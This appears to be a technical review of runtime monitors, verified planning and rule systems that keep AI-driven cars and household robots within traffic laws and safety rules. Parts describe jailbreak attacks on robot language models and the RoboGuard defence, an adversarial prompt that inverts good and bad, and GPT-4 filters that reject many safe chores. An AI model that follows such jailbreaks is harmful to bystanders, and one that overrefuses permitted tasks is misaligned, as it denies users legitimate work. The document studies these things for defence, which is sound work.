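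The repaired plan makes little sense as a whole. Because REDriver changes only one point, the car would cover about 3 metres between the fourth and sixth seconds, then nearly 17 metres in the next two, and still end up past the line on red. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore how the quantities in a plan depend on each other, because modelling this would amount to rebuilding the planner. The method therefore relies on Apollo replanning many times during the approach, with REDriver correcting each new plan. Real plans also have hundreds of points, and the average correction in the tests was less than a metre.

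The threshold has a large effect. Sun and colleagues ran Apollo 7.0 at three simulated junctions where it often broke the formula for China's traffic-light provision, Article 38. The table shows how many runs out of 100 satisfied the formula.

| Junction | Without REDriver | Threshold 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 99 | 80 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 96 | 35 | 24 |
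| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 42 | 43 | 39 |

With a robustness threshold of 0, REDriver changes only plans that already break the rule, which is sometimes too late. At 1.0 or above, it changes too many plans, because many good plans have a robustness of exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans REDriver changed from under 4 per cent to 43 per cent.

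The large gains in the first two rows are little evidence of reduced danger, because Apollo failed at those junctions by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver corrected this by making the car drive on. Article 38 permits but does not require vehicles to pass on green, so the law may not have required the correction. At the T-junction, where traffic was heavy, even the best threshold raised the result by only 10 runs. Apollo sometimes issued a stop command there, which overrides REDriver's repaired path.

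A REDriver check takes under 2.5 milliseconds on average and under 12 at most, which is fast enough for real driving. However, REDriver assumes that the sensor data is accurate.

### Learning how often a situation ends badly

REDriver can look ahead only as far as Apollo's plan, and it uses a single threshold for quantities as different as speed and distance. The 2026 version of *ProbGuard* describes a monitor that avoids both problems by estimating a probability from past runs. The monitor checks which of a few predicates are true at each recorded moment, then counts how often each combination follows another. These counts produce a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

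Suppose the traces contain 200 moments when the light is yellow and the car is moving. At the next moment, nothing has changed in 190 cases, the car has stopped in eight, and it has broken the rule in two. Eight of the ten changes are stops, so a car in this state has an 80 per cent chance of staying safe. ProbGuard issues a warning when that chance falls below a threshold, so it would warn here if the threshold were 90 per cent but not if it were 70 per cent.

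Deadlines complicate the calculation because a car with ten seconds left to stop is less likely to break the rule than one with a tenth of a second left, even if the road looks the same. ProbGuard therefore adds the countdown described in the first section, so each state in the chain consists of a traffic situation and the number of steps remaining. If the countdown runs out, the chain enters a violation state that it can't leave. "Respond within K steps" then becomes "never reach the violation state", and standard software can calculate the probability of that. For instance, a car with an even chance of stopping at each step obeys the rule with probability 0.75 when two steps remain and 0.5 when one remains.

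The driving experiment used Apollo in seven simulated scenarios that end in a violation. For each scenario, the team recorded 30 traces, learned a chain from them, and then measured how many seconds before the violation each monitor first warned of it. A higher threshold makes either monitor stricter.

| Case | Rule | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, 0.4 | REDriver, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
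| 1 | Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2 | Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3 | No collision | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 4 | Red light | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5 | Red light | 6.22 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 8.04 |
| 6 | No collision | 12.57 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| 7 | Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard's longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, which is useless in practice because it also triggered an alarm in every safe scenario tested. A threshold of 0.5 triggered false alarms in 75 per cent of the safe scenarios, and 0.3 triggered none. At 0.3, four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, which is plenty of time to slow down. The other three came less than a second ahead, but a car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds to stop.

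The car might never receive some of those short warnings. Each check takes about 100 milliseconds, as long as one of Apollo's cycles, so the paper suggests checking only once every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If a danger becomes visible only 340 milliseconds before a collision, both can easily happen between two checks.

ProbGuard at 0.3 still clearly beats REDriver in cases 2 and 6. The overall comparison is less conclusive, because the paper gives false-alarm rates only for ProbGuard, and REDriver's best warnings come from a threshold at which it overreacts. The test also isn't independent, since Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun worked on both systems. The driving experiment measured only warnings, so it doesn't show how many of the violations a car could have avoided by acting on them.

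### Why 30 traces certify nothing

ProbGuard claims no formal certification for its driving models, because 30 traces are too few. Its standard is that the estimated probability should lie within 0.1 of the true one, with 95 per cent confidence. Meeting that standard for the single property it checks during a drive would take between 185 and 1,016 traces per model.

Even with that guarantee, any change of state missing from the traces would count as impossible. This is a serious weakness for rare events. A danger that arises in one run out of 30 has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 30 traces. The usual remedy, smoothing, gives every possible but unobserved change a small probability. It also allows a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once.

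For driving, though, the stronger guarantee needs an impractical amount of data. The car's abstract state stays the same from one tenth of a second to the next more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the whole prediction depends on very rare changes, and a tiny error in their probabilities can cause a large error in the result. The required sample size grows with the square of this amplification factor, which is between 10 million and 100 million for the driving models.

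More traces would not fix a poor choice of predicates. If the only predicate about speed is "the car is moving", cars approaching a yellow light at 10 km/h and 80 km/h are in the same state and get the same estimate. The guarantee covers errors in counting but not information that the predicates leave out.

The estimates also depend on the traces used to learn the chain. In a left-turn scenario designed as a stress test, the chain gives a nearly stationary car a 47 per cent risk of collision when nobody with priority is ahead. That may be accurate for this scenario, but it would be far too high for ordinary left turns. A chain learned from dangerous runs will therefore raise false alarms in normal traffic, but normal traffic may not contain any dangerous states to learn from.

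### Keeping a way out at every step

Verified planning accounts for everything the car and other road users could do, however unlikely. Its main tool is the reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in at a given future moment. The software removes states in which the car would overlap space another road user might occupy, along with any later states that can be reached only through them. If no states remain at some moment, the car has no safe way to continue.

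Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 6 m/s², so it needs 8.3 metres to stop. Another vehicle is 7 metres ahead in the same lane, moving at 5 m/s. If that vehicle keeps its speed, the car can slow down without touching it. But if it brakes at 12 m/s², it stops after about 1 metre, which leaves the car only 8 metres. After about 1.35 seconds, every position the car could have reached overlaps with the space the other vehicle might occupy, so the reachable set is empty. With a gap of 9 metres, the car could always stop in time.

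By the time a reachable set is empty, it may be too late to act. In 2020, Christian Pek and colleagues addressed this by having the car keep a fail-safe manoeuvre ready at every step. The planner proposes a short stretch of driving, and the software looks for a manoeuvre that would take the car from the end of that stretch to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The manoeuvre must be safe whatever other road users lawfully do. If the software finds one, the car drives the stretch. Otherwise, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous step.

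The safety argument works by induction. The car starts with a fail-safe manoeuvre available and gives it up only after finding another, so it always has one. The proof does not depend on the planner's quality, which makes the method attractive for planners that nobody can fully inspect, such as neural networks.

Control barrier functions apply a similar idea to the speed or steering command at each instant. An engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe, and the controller lets h shrink only at a rate proportional to its size. For a robot driving straight at a wall 3 metres away, with a required clearance of 0.5 metres and a rate of 1 per second, the highest permitted speed is

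v ≤ 1 × (3 − 0.5) = 2.5 metres per second

At 1 metre from the wall, the speed limit has fallen to 0.5 metres per second. To stay within the limit, the robot must be able to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared at the start, which an engineer has to confirm separately. The industrial arm that Parma and colleagues tested, described in the third section, uses a function of this kind.

### Filtering a language model's driving decisions

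*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachable sets to check driving actions proposed by a large language model. The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three actions, each combining a choice of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane. SanDRA turns each action into a temporal-logic formula. "Accelerate", for example, means that acceleration always stays above 0.2 metres per second squared. SanDRA then works down the list and accepts the first action whose reachable set never becomes empty. If all three fail, the car carries out its fail-safe manoeuvre.

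In one German street scene, a car approaches a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second, and its user has asked it to drive faster. The language model GPT-4o suggests three options, in this order: accelerating into the right lane, moving into that lane at constant speed, or slowing down in the current lane. SanDRA rejects the first two because the car would run into the vehicle ahead. It accepts the third, even after taking into account everything the other road users might do.

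When Lin and colleagues add three German traffic rules to the check, the third action fails too. The car is going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another of the rules forbids unless there is good reason. As in the previous section, the rules conflict because SanDRA joins them with "and". The fail-safe manoeuvre then stops the car. This isn't a violation, because a fail-safe manoeuvre counts as a good reason to brake in the formula.

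Lin and colleagues also compared SanDRA on a simulated motorway with DiLu, an earlier system that uses language models both to choose actions and to check them. They ran four versions of SanDRA. Two assumed that other vehicles would behave in the most likely way, in this case by keeping their speed, and two allowed for everything those vehicles might do. The table gives the results for dense traffic on four lanes.

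| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps spent on fail-safe braking | Steps that kept every rule, out of 30 | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | – | 8.0 | 95 m |
| Likely behaviour | 73% | 7% | 10.9 | 94 m |
| Likely behaviour, with traffic rules | 97% | 25% | 19.9 | 68 m |
| All behaviour | 100% | 7% | 14.1 | 89 m |
| All behaviour, with traffic rules | 100% | 27% | 20.9 | 70 m |

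Planning only for other drivers' likely behaviour is too lax. They sometimes do something else, which may leave the car with no safe action, so even the fail-safe manoeuvre can end in a crash. Allowing for all behaviour prevented every collision and reduced the distance the car covered only slightly. Enforcing the traffic rules made the car far more cautious. It spent about a quarter of its time in emergency braking and covered a fifth less distance, yet it still broke some rule in nearly a third of its steps.

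Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle in front, so it had to brake first. Each run lasted only six seconds, so this braking counts heavily, and results from a longer drive would probably look better. The short runs also limit the evidence for safety, since each row of the table covers 30 runs, or about three minutes of driving. Confidence in the perfect scores therefore has to come mainly from the proof.

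Calculating an exact reachable set is generally infeasible, so SanDRA's filter uses a slightly larger set that is sure to contain it. If the larger set is empty, the action is unsafe, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that the car has a safe path. The fail-safe manoeuvre gives stronger assurance because it is a specific path that the software has checked.

The language model's response time is a more practical obstacle. The safety check took 0.03 seconds on average, but GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 77 metres. A small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible combinations of actions was faster than waiting for either model, so the model helps by choosing sensibly among the safe actions.

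### When stopping is the hazard

With all these systems, the car can end up braking to a halt. AgentSpec has a stop intervention, Apollo's stop command overrides REDriver, and SanDRA's fail-safe manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill in the German street scene. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but whether it is safe for a car depends on who is behind it and where it stops.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 72 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the rear driver takes one second to react. If both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car hits the front car while going 29 km/h faster. If the front car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared and the rear car still brakes at 8, the gap never falls below 11 metres. But the front car then needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25, so it must notice the problem earlier. A warning several seconds ahead is therefore valuable even when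 a late emergency stop would also have obeyed the rule.

A badly written trigger rule can cause such a stop unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues had a language model write a collision rule, and the result stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle is within 5 metres. Parked cars are often that close on an ordinary street. The rule can also brake too late for an obstacle in the car's path. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking at 8 metres per second squared 5 metres before a stationary vehicle still hits it at 38 km/h.

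A car that uses verified planning can still be hit from behind. The guarantee holds only while other road users follow the assumed traffic rules, and a driver who follows too closely is breaking one of them. As with RSS, it guarantees only that the car won't cause a collision. The simulated motorway is also a poor test of this risk, because its other vehicles use a standard formula to keep their distance, whereas human drivers are sometimes distracted.

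Where the car stops also matters. A car that halts in the middle of a junction or on a level crossing can be in serious danger even if it has kept its distance from everyone. In one of the violations in the AgentSpec driving tests, a car stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane and stays there. For motorways, Lin and colleagues suggest that the fail-safe manoeuvre end with the car still moving, following the vehicle ahead under a cruise controller that has been proved correct. Because stopping isn't safe everywhere, developers have to decide for each kind of road which states count as safe.

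## What rules keep a household robot from causing harm?

Developers of driving software can start from a traffic code, but no code of law lists the hazards a robot may create in a kitchen. Many of these hazards don't involve the robot touching anyone. For example, a robot that pours a mug of water on a houseplant has done a useful chore, but pouring it on a laptop would ruin the laptop and may give somebody an electric shock. A system that only keeps the robot's arm a safe distance from people would allow both actions.

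Whether a robot causes harm depends on the combination of action, object and state. Water is fine for a plant but can ruin a laptop, and a lit stove that is safe while someone watches it can start a fire if left unattended. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, add that a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. The robot's job matters too. A demolition robot may be right to pick up a chainsaw and cut through a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the table would be wrong to do so.

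Accident statistics suggest that a full list of rules would be long. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites 62 million injuries and nearly 250,000 preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically, more than half of such deaths happen at home. The leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning, but there are also many kinds of rare accidents that routine precautions such as smoke alarms don't address.

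### Testing robots on dangerous chores

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether robots controlled by language models refuse dangerous chores. It has 750 tasks in simulated homes, 450 of them hazardous and 300 safe. The hazards fall into ten categories, five of harm to people and five of damage to property, which the team drew partly from a 2014 ISO standard for personal care robots. Each safe task is the counterpart of a hazardous one, with a houseplant in place of a laptop, for example. Without the safe tasks, a robot that refused every instruction, or couldn't carry any out, would look perfectly safe.

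Yin and colleagues ran nine agent designs on GPT-4. When the instructions named the objects and actions involved, the most cautious design refused 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks, and six refused almost none. One design wrote workable plans for 69 per cent of the hazardous tasks. The prompts contained no safety warning, so these figures describe what the agents do by default. The agents might do better when told to be careful.

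Some designs completed few hazardous tasks mostly because they planned badly. To separate caution from incompetence, Yin and colleagues compare success on the safe and hazardous tasks that the agent did not refuse. If θ is the success rate on safe tasks and α is the chance of noticing and avoiding a danger, the success rate on hazardous tasks should be θ(1 − α). An agent that completes 70 per cent of safe tasks and 56 per cent of hazardous ones has an α of 0.2, so it deliberately fails 14 per cent of the hazardous ones. This assumes that the two kinds of task are equally difficult, and both do take about five steps on average. For all nine designs, bad planning prevented more hazardous outcomes than refusal and deliberate failure combined, and a robot that is safe for this reason will become more dangerous as its planning improves.

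The wording of an instruction also affects whether a robot refuses it. In a separate set of tasks, Yin and colleagues described the same danger at four levels of abstraction, from "Placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on" to "Causing harm to property". The most cautious design refused 19 per cent of the most concrete instructions and 48 per cent of the most abstract. Abstract instructions often name the harm, but most people would give a household robot concrete ones, which may contain only ordinary kitchen words.

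The simulator has no "wet" state, so in the pouring example it can't record that water has reached a laptop. Yin and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to assess whether the robot's plan would complete the task. Its assessments matched those of human raters about 91 per cent of the time.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most recent model that Yin and colleagues tested, had a slight advantage on most types of hazardous task and a large one only on long tasks with a hidden risk, such as cooking a potato, turning the burner off within two steps and then watering a plant. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of research on robot models, describes a larger benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many agents tested on it perceived a hazard but failed to plan around it.

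### A list of things that may get wet

If robots don't reliably avoid hazards themselves, developers can add rules that stop them. Wang and colleagues did this for SafeAgentBench with AgentSpec, their language for trigger rules. They wrote 12 rules by hand to cover 250 hazardous tasks, and a single rule about pouring covered 96 of these. Whenever the robot is about to pour, the rule looks up the receiving object in a list of things that may get wet. If the object isn't listed, the robot stops. In the notation of the first section, this is

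G(about to pour ⇒ (target on the list ∨ stop))

The list of things the robot may pour water on includes houseplants but not laptops. The robot refuses to pour water on anything that isn't listed, so if nobody thought to include aquariums, it won't top one up. If the list instead named things that must stay dry, the robot would pour water over a hearing aid that nobody had thought to include. The first mistake is much less serious, because the owner only has to fill the aquarium.

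The list covers only the object, though. A houseplant is still on the list when the mug contains bleach or the pot stands on an extension lead. Developers could add predicates for the liquid and for whatever lies underneath, but they would have to foresee each danger.

Without the rules, the robot carried out 79 per cent of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things, 69 per cent of those involving property damage and 15 per cent of those involving electric shock. With them, it carried out no hazardous task in any of the ten categories. One category, liquid and spill damage, was already at 0 per cent without the rules, so the experiment can't show whether they help there. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent, or about one in every 13 tasks the robot would otherwise have completed.

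The zeros are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues developed the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks. They report using a tenth of the hazardous cases to develop the rules and the rest to test them, but all the cases come from the same simulated homes. The result shows that a few rules can cover many similar hazards, but not how many hazards the same 12 rules would miss in a real home.

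Stopping the robot can create another problem. In the laptop task, the rule halts the robot just before it pours, when it is standing beside the laptop with a full mug. A simulated robot can hold the mug there indefinitely, but a real one would need a further rule requiring it to put the mug down somewhere else.

### A stove left on for ten minutes

Some household hazards build up without any single dangerous action. In the main household example of *ProbGuard*, a robot puts water on to boil and then gets a second task, such as fetching a parcel from the porch. Switching on the stove is safe, and so is walking to the porch, but the pot may boil dry if the robot stays away. The rule therefore limits its absence to ten minutes:

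G ¬(stove on ∧ outside the kitchen ∧ away for at least 10 minutes)

A trigger rule that checks this condition directly can't act until the ten minutes are up. A stricter rule against leaving the kitchen with the stove on would prevent the hazard, but it would also stop the robot from carrying a plate to the dining table while the pasta cooks.

ProbGuard, the monitor that estimates risk from past runs, can warn the robot earlier. In the paper's illustration, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. ProbGuard estimates a 0.86 chance that it will stay safe, below the threshold of 0.9, and adds a warning to the language model's prompt with the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The model can then have the robot turn off the stove before leaving.

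As with the driving models, the estimate can only distinguish situations that its predicates distinguish. A robot that left one minute ago gets the same estimate as one that left nine minutes ago, unless developers add the countdown that ProbGuard uses for traffic rules. A timer that calls the robot back after eight minutes would also work and would not need learned probabilities.

The experiment used SafeAgentBench tasks and an agent running on GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard could respond to a predicted danger by halting the robot or by warning the model and letting it plan again.

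| Response | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and preserved 80.4 per cent of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent, but the robot finished only about one task in ten. When it halted at a threshold of 0.3 instead, the robot completed about as many tasks as with warnings, but twice as much unsafe behaviour remained. Warnings are therefore the better choice for a robot that has to be useful, although about one run in seven was still unsafe with them.

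ProbGuard learned a separate model for each task from 30 recorded runs. In a real home, someone would have to build a simulation of the home or let the robot attempt each chore 30 times, including attempts that go wrong. A household model would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the stronger statistical guarantee described in the previous section.

### Constitutions written in ordinary language

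AgentSpec and ProbGuard depend on predicates that somebody has programmed, whereas a robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. The model then decides what the rules mean in a given room. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which begin with a ban on injuring humans. Roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't build those laws into a robot because the laws were in English, an obstacle that language models have since removed.

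Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generate their constitutions from examples instead of general principles. They take an ordinary photograph of a home or office and have a model suggest a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator adds it. The model then writes safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, along with a rule against the unsafe ones. One such rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. To assemble a constitution, software keeps each rule that adds something new and doesn't conflict with the others.

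A model can then amend the rules in rounds, each time generating a situation where a rule gives the wrong result and rewriting the rule to handle it. For instance, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot surgeon from making an incision. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which allows it to operate.

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark from such images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. It measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. They also ran an adversarial version, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

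| Constitution | Ordinary agreement | Adversarial agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines appealing to a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In ordinary use, a two-line constitution did slightly better than one with 128 rules and almost 300,000 characters, evidently because the model supplied most of the judgement. The long constitution did better when the model's own values were unreliable, because a specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, means the same thing whatever the model considers good. The adversarial figure for no constitution exaggerates the difference, since that version used a different question that was easier to corrupt.

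A model needs common sense to apply a constitution, but that common sense may not be enough on its own. Sermanet and colleagues argue that models differ in what they know, and that the small, fast ones suited to robots may know too little. People can also read a constitution, object to a line and change it, which they can't do with a model's common sense.

A written rule still depends on how the model interprets it. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. In another test, it refused to let someone cut a banana because the constitution protected fragile items and the model classified the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is safe to use without common sense. The pouring rule avoids this error as long as the robot identifies the object correctly, because it only compares the object with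 a list.

### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

In September 2025, Jindal and colleagues tested the common sense of three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. The models read descriptions of scenarios, such as a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and picked the most likely injury from four choices. On average, they answered correctly 92.3 per cent of the time.

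The models did worse on questions closer to what a robot has to do. The top score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was 74 per cent. The models were also worse at recognising risks in short generated videos than in text, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. Smaller models, which a robot could run without delay, generally scored lower than large ones.

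The models did worst on the robot's own limits. For example, a model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, then be asked to point at the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 per cent of answers included a forbidden object. The pictures were chosen to contain at least one such object, so the rate in an ordinary room would probably be lower. Even so, a model that can explain why a heavy box is dangerous may still tell the robot to lift it.

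### From a general rule to a formula for one room

RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, splits the job of preventing harm between a language model and a formal checker. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) designed it mainly to defend against jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that a model ignores its safety training. Earlier jailbreaks had made commercial robots collide with people and block emergency exits.

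RoboGuard uses a second language model that never sees the user's request. It receives general rules such as "do not harm humans", a description of the robot's possible actions, and a map of the objects and places nearby. From these it writes temporal-logic formulas for the current surroundings. If the map showed a laptop and a fern, for example, it might turn a rule against damaging property into

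G ¬pour(laptop)

A checker then goes through the robot's plan one action at a time. If the plan satisfies all the formulas, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the checker replaces it with one that satisfies them. In tests with jailbreaking attacks, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3 per cent to under 2.5 per cent, without reducing performance on safe plans.

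Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the user asks for, but nothing guarantees that the formulas are right. If the map leaves out the laptop or labels it as a tray, no formula covers the laptop and the checker approves the pouring. The tests also used a wheeled robot in and around offices, not in a home, where most of the danger comes from innocent requests rather than attacks.

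### Should a robot follow a list or its own judgement?

In SafeAgentBench, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect every planned step and stop the robot if the step looked unsafe. This filter blocked some hazardous tasks, but it also rejected many safe ones and had almost no effect on long tasks with hidden risks. AgentSpec's 12 rules blocked every hazardous task and reduced performance on safe ones by only about four percentage points. The comparison is rough and favors AgentSpec, because people wrote its rules for these specific hazards, while GPT-4 had to identify them unaided. Fixed rules can also be too broad if written carelessly, as with a model-written rule that banned pouring altogether.

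A list therefore works best for harms that are severe and easy to name. Its mistakes are predictable, and an owner can correct one by adding a missing item, such as the aquarium. Judgement is more useful for recognising that an unfamiliar object is electrical or that a particular guest can't eat peanuts, but its mistakes are harder to anticipate.

A household robot, unlike a moving car, can usually wait for a person's answer. If the pouring rule required the robot to ask permission when an object wasn't listed, the robot could ask about the aquarium once and the owner could add it to the list. The robot would still have to ask rarely enough that the owner reads the question before saying yes.

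## Can language models write the rules?

Specialists wrote nearly all the traffic rules in the earlier sections by hand, a few at a time. Even the German motorway set has only nine. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 562 rules for just three cities: Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. Rules also differ from place to place. Drivers may often turn right at a red light in the United States but not in Singapore. Laws change too, and a car has to switch to the new version on the day it takes effect.

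Language models could speed up this work in two ways. They can find the passages of law that apply to a situation, such as roadworks on a wet road, and they can translate those passages into formulas or plain statements of what the car must do. In the tests below, models became fairly good at finding the relevant passages with the right training, but even the best translation methods got at least a quarter of the rules wrong.

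### Finding the provisions that apply

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tested matching on Chinese law. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up a taxonomy of 227 features of road situations, such as "T-intersection". They labelled by hand which features each provision depends on. Then they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a yes-or-no question about each of the roughly 70,000 provision-feature pairs.

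Recall is the share of the applicable features that the model finds. Precision is the share of the features it names that really apply. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Plain prompting, with reasoning switched on | 0.939 | 0.230 | 0.348 |
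| Fine-tuning on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Looking up passages in an official document on scenario categories | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| A learned prompt for each feature | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

The published F1 scores are somewhat lower than the formula gives for the other two columns, probably because they are averages of scores calculated on smaller groups.

With plain prompting, the model found nearly every applicable feature, but about four in five of the features it named were wrong. Jian and colleagues think the model relies on which features usually occur together on real roads instead of on the legal text. If a provision mentions traffic lights, the model also marks "intersection" and "crosswalk" as applicable, even when the provision specifies neither.

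The extra features would make the car obey too few rules, because in the system that Jian and colleagues built, a provision applies only if the current situation has all of its features. If the model wrongly adds "crosswalk" to a provision on traffic lights, the provision no longer applies at a junction with lights but no crosswalk, and the car misses a rule it has to obey. Leaving out a feature makes a provision apply too widely.

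Fine-tuning made the model answer "no" too often, because each provision depends on only a few of the 227 features and "no" is nearly always the right answer.

The best method leaves the model unchanged and puts a short learned prompt before each question. The prompt is 20 strings of numbers, trained separately for each feature. With one shared prompt for all the features, F1 fell to 0.260. Written definitions of each feature scored 0.764, so most of the improvement seems to come from telling the model what each feature means. The learned prompts are much shorter, but they need hand-labelled provisions to train on. The accuracy figures cover only Chinese law, and a country with a different code might need new labels.

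Jian and colleagues also ran their system as a live monitor at a national self-driving competition in China. Twenty systems from research institutions drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. Seventeen crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. More than half failed to give way when required, for example to an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian at a crossing. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings, which is good evidence that it can work on a moving car. But the test was easier for the monitor than ordinary traffic would be, because it received the virtual vehicles' paths directly instead of having to detect the vehicles with sensors. The violation rates are also a poor guide to cars on sale, given how the team chose the scenarios.

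### Translating a provision into a formula

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), an early translation system, prompts a language model to turn a traffic rule into metric temporal logic, the logic used for the German motorway and junction rules. The prompt contains a template of permitted operators, a list of predicates and two worked examples that show how to break a rule into parts, translate each part and join the results. A separate program then checks that the formula is grammatical.

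The team paired 50 rules, mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, with formulas. GPT-4 translated 72.91 per cent of the rules correctly when given step-by-step examples and 43.75 per cent without them. These percentages correspond to 35 and 21 rules out of 48, presumably because two of the 50 served as examples. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the kinds of mistake it made are more informative than its score.

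None of its formulas broke the grammar. Most of the errors were in logical connectives, such as "and" and "or", and wrong predicates were the next most common. One rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads", which means either one. Only the GPT models translated this correctly. A formula with "and" would apply only when the car was at a roundabout and a crossroads at once, so nearly every car would satisfy it vacuously.

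Manas and colleagues also did some of the hardest work themselves before giving the text to the model. The StVO requires drivers to choose a speed at which they can always control the vehicle, and the team replaced such wording with more concrete terms, such as a speed below the maximum limit. The speed limit rule is easy to translate, but a car can obey it on sheet ice and still slide off the road.

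People can get the logic wrong too. One worked example in the prompt concerns a car that must signal for some time before overtaking. With a time of three seconds, the formula is

G(overtaking ⇒ P[0,3] signalling)

Here P[0,3] means "at some moment in the past three seconds", so a single blink is enough. To require the signal throughout, the formula would have to be

G(overtaking ⇒ ¬P[0,3] ¬signalling)

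which says that the signal was off at no moment in those three seconds. A model that copies the example faithfully will repeat the mistake.

### Four stages and a solid white line

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, translate rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. They prompt GPT-4.1 to work in four stages. First, the model identifies who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. Second, it describes the road scene in ordinary language, including the rule's unstated assumptions, such as that a solid white line can separate opposing traffic. Third, it writes the code with a short explanation. Finally, it puts everything in a standard format.

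The test set consists of 20 rules that German courts derived from the solid white line. One rule forbids drivers to cross the line to overtake a vehicle waiting to turn left. The four-stage prompt produced 15 correct translations. A simpler prompt with 19 worked examples produced 12, and a version that used a restricted form of English produced 11.

The comparison is weak evidence that the four stages help. The four-stage version gained four rules and lost one compared with the simpler prompt. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

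The errors resemble those in the 2024 work. In a rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the simpler prompt produced "and" instead of "or", while the four-stage prompt produced the correct word. No method correctly translated a rule that forbids drivers to begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The translations failed to connect the narrow lane with the ban.

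Even a correct translation may be impossible to run on a car. The model turned "safe distance" into a predicate with that name and gave no number. Zin and colleagues rightly count this as faithful to the text, but somebody still has to choose the number. Two of the methods were also marked correct on the rule that drivers may cross the line only in exceptional cases, although a car would need a definition of those cases.

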